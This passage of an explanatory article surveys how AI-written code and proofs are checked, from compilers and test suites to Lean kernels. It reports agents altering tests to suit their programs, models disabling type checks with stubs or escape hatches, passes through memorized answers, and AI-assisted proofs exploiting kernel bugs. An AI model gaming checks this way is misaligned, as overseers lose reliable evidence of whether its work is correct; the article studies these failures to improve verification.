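The decoder does harm because it rejects some valid TypeScript, such as calls to functions that the program defines later. Of 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled, 982 failed the decoder's own type check. In one of them, the model had called `isPalindrome` before defining it. With the decoder on, the model wrote `is`, couldn't complete `isPalindrome`, and called the existing function `isNaN` instead. The resulting program compiled but did the wrong thing. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

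Biagiola and colleagues tested TOML, a simple format for configuration files, because they could enforce its complete grammar and so separate the effect of gaps in the rules from that of constraints in general. With the grammar enforced, Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1%, while an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at 62.5%. When they then forbade the optional space before an equals sign, the Qwen model's share fell to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. The complete grammar didn't prevent duplicate keys, which break a rule about meaning rather than syntax.

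Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues use the real compiler rather than reimplementing its rules. While the model writes Rust, a small program completes the unfinished code with placeholders so that the ordinary Rust compiler can check it. If the compiler finds a genuine error, the model gets the error message and starts again from there or from an earlier point. The method works with commercial models, whose token probabilities outsiders can't alter. Across seven models and two kinds of task, the share of outputs that failed to compile was 65.9% without feedback, 20.7% with feedback after each complete attempt, and 13.1% when feedback during writing was added.

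Their results for Claude Opus 4.8, which translated C libraries into Rust, show how feedback changes what a successful compilation means. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Compiler feedback | Compiles | Passes the unit tests | Share of compiling programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 32.0% | 66% |
| After each attempt | 92.5% | 61.0% | 66% |
| Also during writing | 97.4% | 62.3% | 64% |

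Without feedback, 32% of translations pass the tests, compared with 66% of those that compile. With feedback during writing, the figures are 62% and 64%. Feedback made the translations much better, but it also meant that knowing a translation compiles helps little in predicting whether it passes the tests.

### Static analysers and security

A program can compile and do its job but still have security weaknesses. Static analysers look for these weaknesses in source code without running it. For example, a rule for SQL injection flags code where text from a web request can reach a database command without passing through a function that makes it safe. An analyser misses any weakness that its rules don't describe.

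An analyser can find far fewer weaknesses than human reviewers do. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test of GitHub Copilot in which each prompt targeted a particular weakness. The analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the code samples, and human reviewers found it in 73.84%. If the reviewers were right, at least two thirds of the samples that CodeQL passed were vulnerable.

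An analyser can also flag safe code, so a high number of warnings doesn't prove that code is insecure. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that at least 73% of the snippets from each of seven tools were vulnerable, according to CodeQL and GPT-4o. The tools were from Claude 3's generation, and the prompts came from a collection designed to provoke weaknesses, so the figure doesn't apply to everyday code from current models.

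Attacking the finished program gives firmer evidence, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists. The benchmark BaxBench has models write complete web backends and attacks the ones that pass its functional tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports that the attacks succeed against about half of them. A failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe, so this is a lower bound on the share that are insecure. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a similar result from SusVibes, a benchmark for coding agents working in real repositories. Most of the agents' functionally correct solutions were insecure, even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability.

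A security check on its own can pass code that doesn't work. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tested methods meant to make models write safer code, and 37% to 60% of the outputs counted as secure but didn't work. A program that crashes, for example, has no exploitable database command. Static analysis therefore needs to be paired with a functional test.

### Looking up packages

Models sometimes write code that imports packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these package names and wait for someone to install it, which is called *slopsquatting*. The obvious defence is to look up each name in the public registry, which for Python is PyPI, and reject the code if the name is missing.

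Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, combined this lookup with a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry data. Half of the invented packages they flagged were already on PyPI, so the lookup alone would have passed them. Many were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The name `pil` is an easy mistake because Python programs import the image library Pillow under the name `PIL`. The exact share is uncertain because the classifier is a learned model and can be wrong.

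The lookup is deterministic at any given moment, but it checks names against a list that strangers can extend. If an attacker registers an invented name, the lookup will accept a name it would previously have rejected, even though neither the code nor the checker has changed. A list of approved packages that the project maintains avoids this problem, though someone has to vet each addition.

### Switching the type checker off

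The language's designers write the rules of a type system, but a program's own annotations determine many of the types the checker enforces. When the generator writes those annotations, it writes part of its own specification. Most languages also let programmers switch some checks off, which is useful when they need to call an old library that has no types or when they know something about a value that the checker can't infer.

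| Language | Feature | Effect | Setting or rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | `any` | Turns off most checks on a value | `no-explicit-any` |
| TypeScript | `x as T` | Makes the checker treat x as type T, with no test at run time | `consistent-type-assertions`, set to `never` |
| TypeScript | `@ts-ignore` comment | Hides errors on the next line | `ban-ts-comment` |
| Python | `Any` | Turns off most checks on a value | `disallow_any_explicit` in mypy |
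| Python | `# type: ignore` comment | Hides errors on that line | `enableTypeIgnoreComments`, set to `false`, in Pyright |
| Rust | `unsafe` | Permits operations whose memory safety the compiler can't verify | `forbid(unsafe_code)` |
| Rust | `todo!()` | Stands in for a value of any type and stops the program if reached | `clippy::todo` |

The TypeScript rules in the table belong to typescript-eslint, an add-on to the code checker ESLint. TypeScript's own `strict` option rejects many values that would otherwise default to `any`, but it allows a programmer to write `any` explicitly. In Python, mypy by default doesn't check the body of a function that has no type annotations. Its option `disallow_untyped_defs` reports such functions as errors.

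Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues insert placeholders into unfinished Rust code. Each one calls a function that, like `todo!()`, can have any return type and stops the program if it runs. A model told to make code compile can do the same, much as Claude did with its stubs during the Bun port.

The compile rates in the TypeScript and Rust experiments don't show how often models resort to such features, because any program that compiles without errors counts as a success. A team can measure this by counting the features in the generated code before and after the model receives the compiler's errors. If the count rises as the errors disappear, the model is removing checks as well as faults. Forbidding the features works only if the model can't change the settings that forbid them. ESLint, for example, obeys comments in the code that disable its rules unless it is run with `--no-inline-config`.

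## Test suites and who writes them

A test suite runs the program, so it can catch a wrong formula that a type checker accepts. But passing shows only that the program produced the expected results on the inputs tested. The expected results may be wrong, and the program may fail on other inputs.

The circle mistake that many coding agents made in the missile experiment illustrates both limits. Suppose a model writes a function that checks whether three points fit inside a circle of radius r. The function computes R, the radius of the circle through all three points, and returns true if R ≤ r. The model then writes three tests and calculates the expected results with the same formula.

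| Points | r | Result the model expects | Function's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 4) | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 4) | 2 | no | no | no |
| (0, 0), (8, 0), (4, 1) | 5 | no | no | yes |

The function passes all three tests. In the last row R is 8.5, but a circle of radius 4 centred on (4, 0) contains all three points, so they fit when r is 5. The third test is actively harmful because a correct function would fail it.

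*Test coverage* is the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision. The three tests reach 100% on both measures, even though the function lacks the separate rule it needs for flat triangles. Coverage tools can find untested code, but they can't detect a missing case because they measure only the code that exists.

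### Why more tests of the same kind stop helping

The problems in HumanEval have 7.7 tests each on average. EvalPlus, a 2023 benchmark, showed early on that such small suites overstate correctness. It altered existing inputs to produce about 80 times as many tests and ran a reference solution to get the expected results. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pass rates fell by 15% as a result.

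Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in LiveCodeBench, a newer collection of contest problems with larger suites. They took model-written solutions that had passed its private tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own tests. Those tests exposed errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

These percentages are shares of the passing solutions, so they don't show what share of wrong solutions pass. If every correct solution passes and 40% of the passing solutions are wrong, the suite accepts 17% of wrong solutions when models solve 20% of the problems, and 67% when they solve 50%. Ma and colleagues measured this share directly by running LiveCodeBench's tests on wrong solutions that people had submitted to 101 contest problems. Forty tests per problem caught 78.9% of the wrong solutions, but they caught every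 known wrong solution for only 19.6% of the problems.

Adding tests helps less and less if the new tests resemble the old ones. Let p be the average chance that one test exposes the error in a wrong program, and let c be the average correlation between tests, which is high when they tend to expose the same programs. Then n tests are worth roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones, and the chance that the suite catches a wrong program is about

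1 − (1 − p)^(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

As n grows, this approaches 1 − (1 − p)^(1/c), which is less than 1. With invented values of p = 0.1 and c = 0.05, 100 tests catch about 83% of wrong programs, and an unlimited number would catch about 88%. If the tests were independent, 100 would catch more than 99.9%. The formula is an approximation, but the detection rate in Ma and colleagues' experiments with random inputs also leveled off well below 100%.

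### Suites that existed before the model's work

A test suite that existed before the model started can't contain that model's misreading of the task. The port of Bun from Zig to Rust is the clearest case. It came to more than a million lines of code, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, far too many for a person to review closely in 11 days. The programmer Willison (2026) points out that Bun's tests could act as a *conformance suite*, a set of tests that any implementation should pass. Willison also quotes Sumner, who had not expected the port to work but decided to merge it after a high share of the tests began to pass and he saw how closely the Rust code matched the original. Sumner later counted 19 regressions, which the tests had not caught, since the whole suite had passed.

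Andreas Kling took a similar approach when he began porting the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird web browser to Rust with AI help. Willison reports that Kling started with parts of the engine that were relatively self-contained and had extensive tests.

SWE-bench also relies on tests that people wrote before the models' attempts. Many of these tests come from the same change that fixed the original bug. This causes trouble because the programmers wanted to confirm their own fix and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

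In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 Verified problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material faults in the tests, the problem description or both in 59.4% of the 138.

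In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests depended on implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task asks for type annotation support in a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test of its behavior runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one missing root of an equation, but its tests come from a change that fixed three problems. Models often fixed the missing root and failed on the other two. Another 5.1% had other faults.

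OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, where false rejects are most common, so the 59.4% does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share across the whole benchmark would be about 16%. The audit is also a poor measure of false passes, because this selection would rarely have included problems with overly lenient tests.

Some models passed faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the web framework Django. Such a pass may show that the model has memorized the published answer.

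OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Engineers reviewed the flagged tasks in parallel, five per task, and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

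Tests that require a particular implementation, hidden tests for requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and misleading instructions all cause false rejects. The fourth kind of fault, low test coverage, lets incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in only 4.1%. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lenient tests, memory or a lucky guess at what the tests checked.

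The Bun and SWE-bench tests differ largely in which parts of a program they use. Bun's tests run JavaScript and check the results, which had to stay the same after the port. A test that imports an internal function by name requires a name that the task doesn't specify. An existing suite is therefore fairer when it uses an interface that the new program has to preserve.

### Tests that people write for the task

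People who write tests for a particular task can match them to its wording, but they still make mistakes, often in the code around the tests. To build *VerifierBench*, a benchmark of how well models write checkers, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks and examined the checkers that came with them. They removed 45 of the tasks because of confirmed defects.

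The 45 included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line. In 35 of them, the program that read the test log counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the agent had to filter JavaScript out of web pages, and the checker opened the result in a browser to see whether an alert appeared. When the browser failed to start, no alert appeared, so the checker recorded a pass. In five tasks from a different benchmark, the answer key conflicted with the published rules about leaving out default arguments.

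None of these faults depends on the model being tested. A skipped test counts as a pass for every model, although a model trained or tuned on the benchmark could learn to exploit it. People can also find such faults by running a solution that does nothing and checking whether it fails.

### Tests that the generator writes

Much new code has no existing test suite, and writing one by hand takes time, so many pipelines ask the generator for tests as well. How well this works depends heavily on whether the model supplies only the inputs or also the expected outputs. When Ma and colleagues had models write 50 complete tests for each contest problem, many of the expected outputs were wrong. The suites often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions written by people, and caught every known wrong solution for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily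 but did much worse on official tests from the contest site AtCoder.

The finite element method predicts how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving equations for them together. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave six models 17 finite element programming tasks. The models worked in two agent systems that let them run and revise their code. In 249 of 1,020 runs, the agent submitted a program that failed the independent benchmark tests. Hamdi and colleagues examined what the agents had done to check their own work.

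In 71 of the 249 cases (28.5%), the program and its expected results shared an error or an untested assumption. One task asked for the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both the program and the expected results. The program passed the model's own tests but failed four of the five benchmark tests.

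Other weaknesses were more common, and a run could have several. In 73.1% of the failed runs the agents had left relevant shapes, loads or outputs untested, and in 70.3% they had relied on general properties that many wrong programs also have. In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a numerical error larger than the displacement it was supposed to predict, so an answer of zero would have passed. In 12.0% of cases the agents had changed a test, or their interpretation of its result, to suit the program.

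The percentages are approximate because models classified the cases. Three models agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth settled the rest. The percentages also cover only failed submissions. About 7% of all 1,020 runs had a shared error.

The metal example shows that a misreading can enter both a program and its tests, but not how much it changes the tests. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured that change by adding one false statement to the description of each programming task, for example that a list is sorted. Models wrote both programs and tests from the altered description, while the hidden tests stayed the same.

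The share of tests with inputs that violated the false statement, such as an unsorted list, fell by 9.6 percentage points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and by 12.9 and 18.9 points for models with 14 and 32 billion. A true but irrelevant statement had little effect. The models given the false statement thus left out many, though not all, of the tests that could have exposed it.

In one problem, the tests favored a program that assumed every number after the first even one in a list was also even. A correct program was among the 64 candidates, but none of the tests included a list with an odd number after the first even one, which would have exposed the error. More tests from the same source hardly helped. With the smallest Qwen model on an extended version of HumanEval, they raised the share of correct final choices from 77.0% to 78.0%, while a separate robustness check that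 did not rely on the premise raised it to 81.8%. Removing the false statement from only the test writer's description also helped. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may flag a false premise more often.

In VerifierBench, models write a complete checker from a task's instructions and environment, without seeing a solution. Yin and colleagues run each checker on a hidden collection of correct and incorrect solutions, 4,993 in all. The 19 models' checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of the incorrect solutions and accepting 67.4% of the correct ones.

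The high rejection rates are partly due to checkers that rejected every solution they received. Such a checker rejects 100% of incorrect solutions but is useless, because it also rejects every correct one. In detailed records for nine models, these checkers accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejects.

The models could test their checkers before submitting them, and Yin and colleagues looked at 16 faulty checkers to see why testing had not caught the faults. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that fitted its own mistaken assumption. One checker for a Django repair rejected changes to files named `__init__.py`, although a valid repair could edit one. The agent tested the checker with a repair in another file, saw that repair pass, and never tried one that edited `__init__.py`. Extra tests with wrong repairs would not have helped, because the checker could reject a wrong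 repair for the wrong reason. In the other eight cases, the agent submitted its checker without ever seeing it accept a complete, correct solution. Yin and colleagues chose the 16 to explain failures, so the even split does not show how common either pattern is.

Hamdi and colleagues also separated the roles of coder and tester. The coder wrote the program, and the tester wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code or the coder's conversation. Only the tester could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%. When each model worked alone without running any code, the estimate was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable.

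The separate tester may account for only part of the improvement, because the pair could also run code, revise it and use more computation. Hamdi and colleagues did not compare the pair with a single agent on the same budget. In the 170 runs with the two models in either role, the tester also approved 16 programs that then failed the benchmark.

A test result applies only to the version of the code that produced it. In 15 of the failed finite-element runs, the agent changed the program after its last test and submitted the untested version. Old results can also mislead a model that is revising its work. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model programs that were already correct, together with a test report. The model broke 34 of 135 programs when the report described failures in an earlier, faulty version, but only 4 of 135 when the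 report was current. A pipeline can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the code with each test result and rejecting any result whose fingerprint doesn't match the current code.

### Mutation testing

Three older techniques can make tests depend less on the generator's understanding of the task, though they address different weaknesses. *Mutation testing* checks the suite itself. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected the change. If none fails, either the change doesn't affect the program's behavior or the suite lacks a test that would detect it.

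In the circle function, a tool might replace R ≤ r with R < r. All three tests in the table still pass, so the suite doesn't check what happens when the points only just fit. Adding a test with the first triangle and r = 2.5 would detect the change, since R is exactly 2.5 for that triangle.

Mutation testing has improved the suite, but the circle mistake remains. The tool treats the current program as correct and only checks whether a test fails when the program is changed. If someone replaced the formula with the right one, the third test would fail, and a mutation tool would count this as a success for the suite. Mutation testing exposes weak inputs and lenient comparisons, but it can't supply expected results that are independent of the generator.

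Hamdi and colleagues used a stricter variant to score tests that fifteen models wrote from a description, without seeing a solution. A test counted only if it accepted a trusted reference program and rejected every faulty program assigned to it. Requiring the test to accept the reference catches the error that ordinary mutation testing misses. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate at 82.6%, and Gemma 4 31B the lowest at 34.7%. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time, and 74.3% of its tests succeeded. A model that is better at writing programs is therefore not necessarily better at writing tests, although the scores depend on which faulty programs the researchers chose.

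Mutation can also test checkers. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 changes to the checkers they kept, each removing or weakening one rule. Every change altered the verdict on at least one solution in their collection. Because they kept only tasks that met this condition, the result shows that their collection is sensitive to missing rules, not that benchmarks generally are.

### Property-based testing

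A *property-based test* states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs, looking for one that breaks it. Nobody has to work out the expected result for each input, so the test need not repeat the formula used by the AI that wrote the code.

For the circle function, the tool could choose a centre at random and then three points no farther than r from it. These points always fit inside a circle of radius r, so the correct answer is yes. With r = 5 and a centre at (4, 0), the tool might pick (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 1), the flat triangle from the table. The function returns no, so the test fails. Flat triangles are common among points chosen this way, so a few dozen attempts would almost certainly expose the mistake. Random tests of the complete missile program were much less effective, because the mistake rarely changed the program's final output.

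The choice of property matters a great deal. The answer shouldn't change if all three points move the same distance in the same direction, or if they are listed in a different order. The faulty function obeys both rules, so testing them wouldn't reveal the fault. A generator could even write its misreading into a property, such as "if R is greater than r, the answer is no".

In one of Hamdi and colleagues' runs with a separate tester, a rule about movement exposed an error. Fable was writing a program for a material that can stretch a long way, and its first version matched a known solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra's suite of 15 tests nevertheless found seven failures, and a correction reduced them to four. Astra then moved every point on the material's boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but the program put an interior point in the wrong place. Fable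 traced the error to an incorrect derivative, and the next version passed the benchmark and all 27 tests Astra had written by then.

An agent can easily read too much into such properties, as other runs show. While writing a program for vibrating structures, GLM-5.2 checked that a matrix was symmetric and that the structure responded correctly to rigid motion, and concluded from this that the method was right. The program failed when the benchmark used distorted pieces instead of regular cubes.

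### Differential testing

*Differential testing* runs two implementations on the same inputs and reports any difference in their outputs. The second implementation can be slow, as long as it is simple. For three points, it could draw three circles, each with one side of the triangle as its diameter, and a fourth through all three points, then choose the smallest circle that contains every point. On the flat triangle, this circle has a radius of 4, so the second implementation returns yes when r is 5, while the original function returns no.

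If two programs give different answers for the same input, at least one is wrong, but someone has to check the specification to find out which. Agreement is weaker evidence. A function that only answers yes or no can be wrong in just one way on a given input, so two programs with the circle mistake would always agree. This is a serious risk when models write both programs, since many of the agents' missile programs shared that mistake. An older version that has been in use for years, or a program based on a different method, makes a better comparison.

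A model can write tests by comparing a faulty program with its corrected version. Programming contest sites store such pairs, because people often submit a faulty solution and then fix it. Ma and colleagues had a model study these pairs and write tests with inputs on which the two versions differ. They compared these tests with random inputs on 270 recent problems, using 50 tests for each. A trusted solution supplied the expected results in every case.

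| Source of the test inputs | Wrong solutions caught | Problems with every known wrong solution caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Differences between wrong and corrected solutions | 88.2% | 26.7% |
| Those differences plus an analysis of correct solutions | 90.6% | 32.6% |

Some of the gain may come from the more detailed instructions the model received. The wrong solutions were also written by people. Ma and colleagues found that models' errors are less varied than people's, so the rates for generated code could differ. Even the best of these suites accepted at least one known wrong solution on about two thirds of the problems.

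## Proof checkers

A mathematical proof can cover every case, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs someone chose. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks each step of a proof that people or models have written in a formal language. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used examples. Mathematicians use them for theorems, and engineers use them to prove that a program meets its specification on all inputs.

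Proof assistants separate finding a proof from checking it. Finding one can take months and use any method, including guesswork. A comparatively small program called the *kernel* then checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules of the logic.

Lean's kernel is a type checker, but Lean's types can express far more than those of TypeScript or Rust. Take the statement that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean this statement is a type, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, and a proof of it is a program of that type:

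```
fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The program takes `h`, a proof of "P and Q", and returns its two parts in reverse order. The kernel infers that `h.2` proves Q and `h.1` proves P, so the pair proves "Q and P", as the statement requires. If the program returned `h.1` first, the types wouldn't match and the kernel would reject it.

The kernel checks the program the same way whether a person, a language model or a *tactic* wrote it. A tactic is a small program that searches for proofs of a certain kind. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describe a bug in the tactic `grind`, which could treat two forms of the same value as different. In one case `grind` produced a faulty proof, and the kernel rejected it.

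Kernels can also reject correct proofs, usually because they hit a resource limit. Before that release, Lean's limit on how deeply steps could be nested depended on the computer's stack, a region of memory whose size varies between systems, so the same proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The limit is now a setting that users can raise.

### Proof objects and small kernels

The one-line program above is a *proof object*, a complete record of the proof. A system that produces proof objects meets the *de Bruijn criterion*, because a separate program can check them. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, points out that this checker "can be written by somebody who absolutely distrusts the supplied proof". That person has to trust only their own program and the logic itself.

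Proof objects can take up a lot of memory. In 1972, when Robin Milner was working on the proof assistant Stanford LCF, dozens of researchers shared his laboratory's computer, which could address little more than a megabyte. The *LCF architecture*, which came out of this work, doesn't need to store proofs. A theorem is a value of a protected type, and only the kernel's functions can create such a value, each by applying one rule of the logic. Every theorem must therefore have come from valid steps. Isabelle and HOL Light, a small proof assistant, work this way.

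An LCF system normally keeps no proof for a second checker to examine, although some can record their proofs on request. Lean's proof objects make independent checking much easier, which matters because the kernel, like any program, can have bugs.

### Four ways to validate a Lean proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is sensible even if the model has no bad intentions, because a model that tries thousands of proofs until one passes may find one that passes only because of a bug in the checker.

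The manual then describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it does | What it adds protection against | What it still trusts, besides the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Show that the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement | Unfinished proofs of this theorem, honest bugs in tactics | The imported files and any axioms they declare |
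| `#print axioms` | Lists every axiom that the theorem and its dependencies use | Gaps in earlier results, added axioms | The honesty of the imported files' authors |
| `lean4checker` | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Code that inserts unchecked theorems, bugs in how Lean manages the kernel's state | The format of the stored files, the safety of the build, the usual meaning of the symbols |
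| `comparator` | Builds the proof in isolation, replays an exported copy and compares its statement with a trusted one | Malicious code in the build, a changed meaning of the statement | The trusted statement, the isolation, comparator itself |

The check marks can mislead because Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. A theorem whose proof contains `sorry` gets a warning, but a theorem that merely uses an unfinished result from another file still gets its marks. Lean treats each `sorry` as an axiom, so the command `#print axioms` reveals it. For a finished proof, the command should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. These state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that elements declared equivalent become equal in a quotient.

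In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the proof's axiom list contains the three standard axioms and one more, which comes from a tactic named `native_decide`. This tactic settles a claim by running compiled code. That is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, so the bogus proof could pass without any fault in the kernel.

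The manual gives the name of the axiom that shows a proof relies on the compiler as `Lean.trustCompiler`, but the Fermat list has a longer name that includes the theorem's name. A script that searched only for the manual's name would have missed it, while one that accepts only the three standard axioms would have caught it. The stricter tools, `lean4checker` and `comparator`, can't check proofs of this kind because they have no access to the compiler.

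Some misleading proofs get through the axiom list and `lean4checker` too. Lean lets authors redefine symbols, which is useful because mathematicians use the plus sign for many operations. Suppose an imported file redefines + on whole numbers so that the result is always 5. The line "2 + 2 = 5" is then true, but a reader who assumes the usual meaning of + will misread it. The kernel works with the new definition, so the proof is valid, needs no unusual axiom and passes every replay.

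With `comparator`, the reader writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile, so the tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates that code from the rest of the machine. The tool then exports the proof as plain data, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that the theorem matches the trusted one. If the trusted file uses the ordinary plus sign, the redefined "2 + 2 = 5" doesn't match. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses `comparator` to verify every submission automatically.

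The manual is less consistent about when to use `comparator`. It says only high-risk settings, such as competitions with large prizes, should need it. But if unreviewed AI proofs count as malicious, an ordinary pipeline that accepts them needs `comparator` too.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even `comparator` relies on the kernel, and in July 2026 the kernel proved unreliable. The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

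On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, a separate kernel Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true. In standard logic every statement follows from False, so the same trick could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture just as easily. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after his report.

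*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by the forum user skybrian, quotes the main passages of a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The bug was in the kernel's handling of *inductive types*, which authors define by listing the ways to build a value. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This is a nested type, because its definition mentions trees inside another type, the list. To check a nested type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. Some types have parameters that none of their values use, and these parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the author had put there.

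Ordinary Lean code couldn't exploit the gap, because the part of Lean that reads source files checks those parameters. To exploit it, someone had to write a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Nanoda did check the parameters, but it failed to verify a type name when a proof extracted one component of a larger structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it, a week before the report on the official kernel. Nanoda accepted Kumar's disproof only in its outdated version.

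The two bugs were unrelated, but one proof could exploit both because the official kernel skipped an expression entirely. An author could put anything there, including an expression that nanoda would inspect and wrongly accept. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's note for the corrected release, warns that a proof could combine the kernel bug with unrelated bugs in other checkers in the same way. It also confirms that the kernel bug worked against `comparator`.

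Kumar believes the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests that models have become good enough to find such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) supports him with another case from the same month, crediting Patrick Hulin with finding a different soundness bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that bug, so `comparator`, which keeps the two apart, was safe from it.

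### How much a second kernel adds

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. That conclusion fits this case, since someone who had run the then-current version of nanoda on July 25 would have seen the disproof fail.

But the case also shows why multiplying two checkers' small error rates can be badly wrong when something is searching for a proof that passes both. The official kernel and nanoda each accept some set of wrong proofs. A proof with an honest mistake passes both only if it happens to be in both sets, which may be extremely unlikely. A search succeeds if the sets share even one proof that it can reach. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that cross-checking works because a bug in one version of the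 kernel is unlikely to exist in another. That is a good reason to trust cross-checking to catch accidental errors, but Kumar's disproof didn't need the same bug in both versions.

Lean4lean, another alternative kernel, did have the same bug. Its developers wrote it in Lean, whereas the official kernel is in C++, but they ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so it was hardly an independent check on that part. Using a different programming language protects against errors made in writing the code, but it doesn't help if the programmer copies logic that is missing a check.

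The Lean Kernel Arena compares such checkers directly. In a January discussion on the Lean community's chat, Breitner, Henson and colleagues (2026) describe a deliberately narrow test, in which each checker receives a text file with an exported proof and decides whether the proof is good. The arena leaves out the steps that produce the file. This makes the results easier to interpret, but several kernels can all accept an export that is itself wrong. One participant noted that nanoda checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, almost twice as fast as the official kernel, so a second check needn't be slow.

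An arena can only include the bad proofs that someone has thought of. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers looked for more. Their August release lists twelve kernel changes. Five fix soundness bugs, two of which (including the Collatz bug) affected `comparator`. Another addresses a possible soundness problem, and the remaining six mostly add precautionary checks. In the release notes, the developers advise running external checkers such as nanoda as well, which would protect users against bugs that survive the export.

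### How much belongs in the kernel

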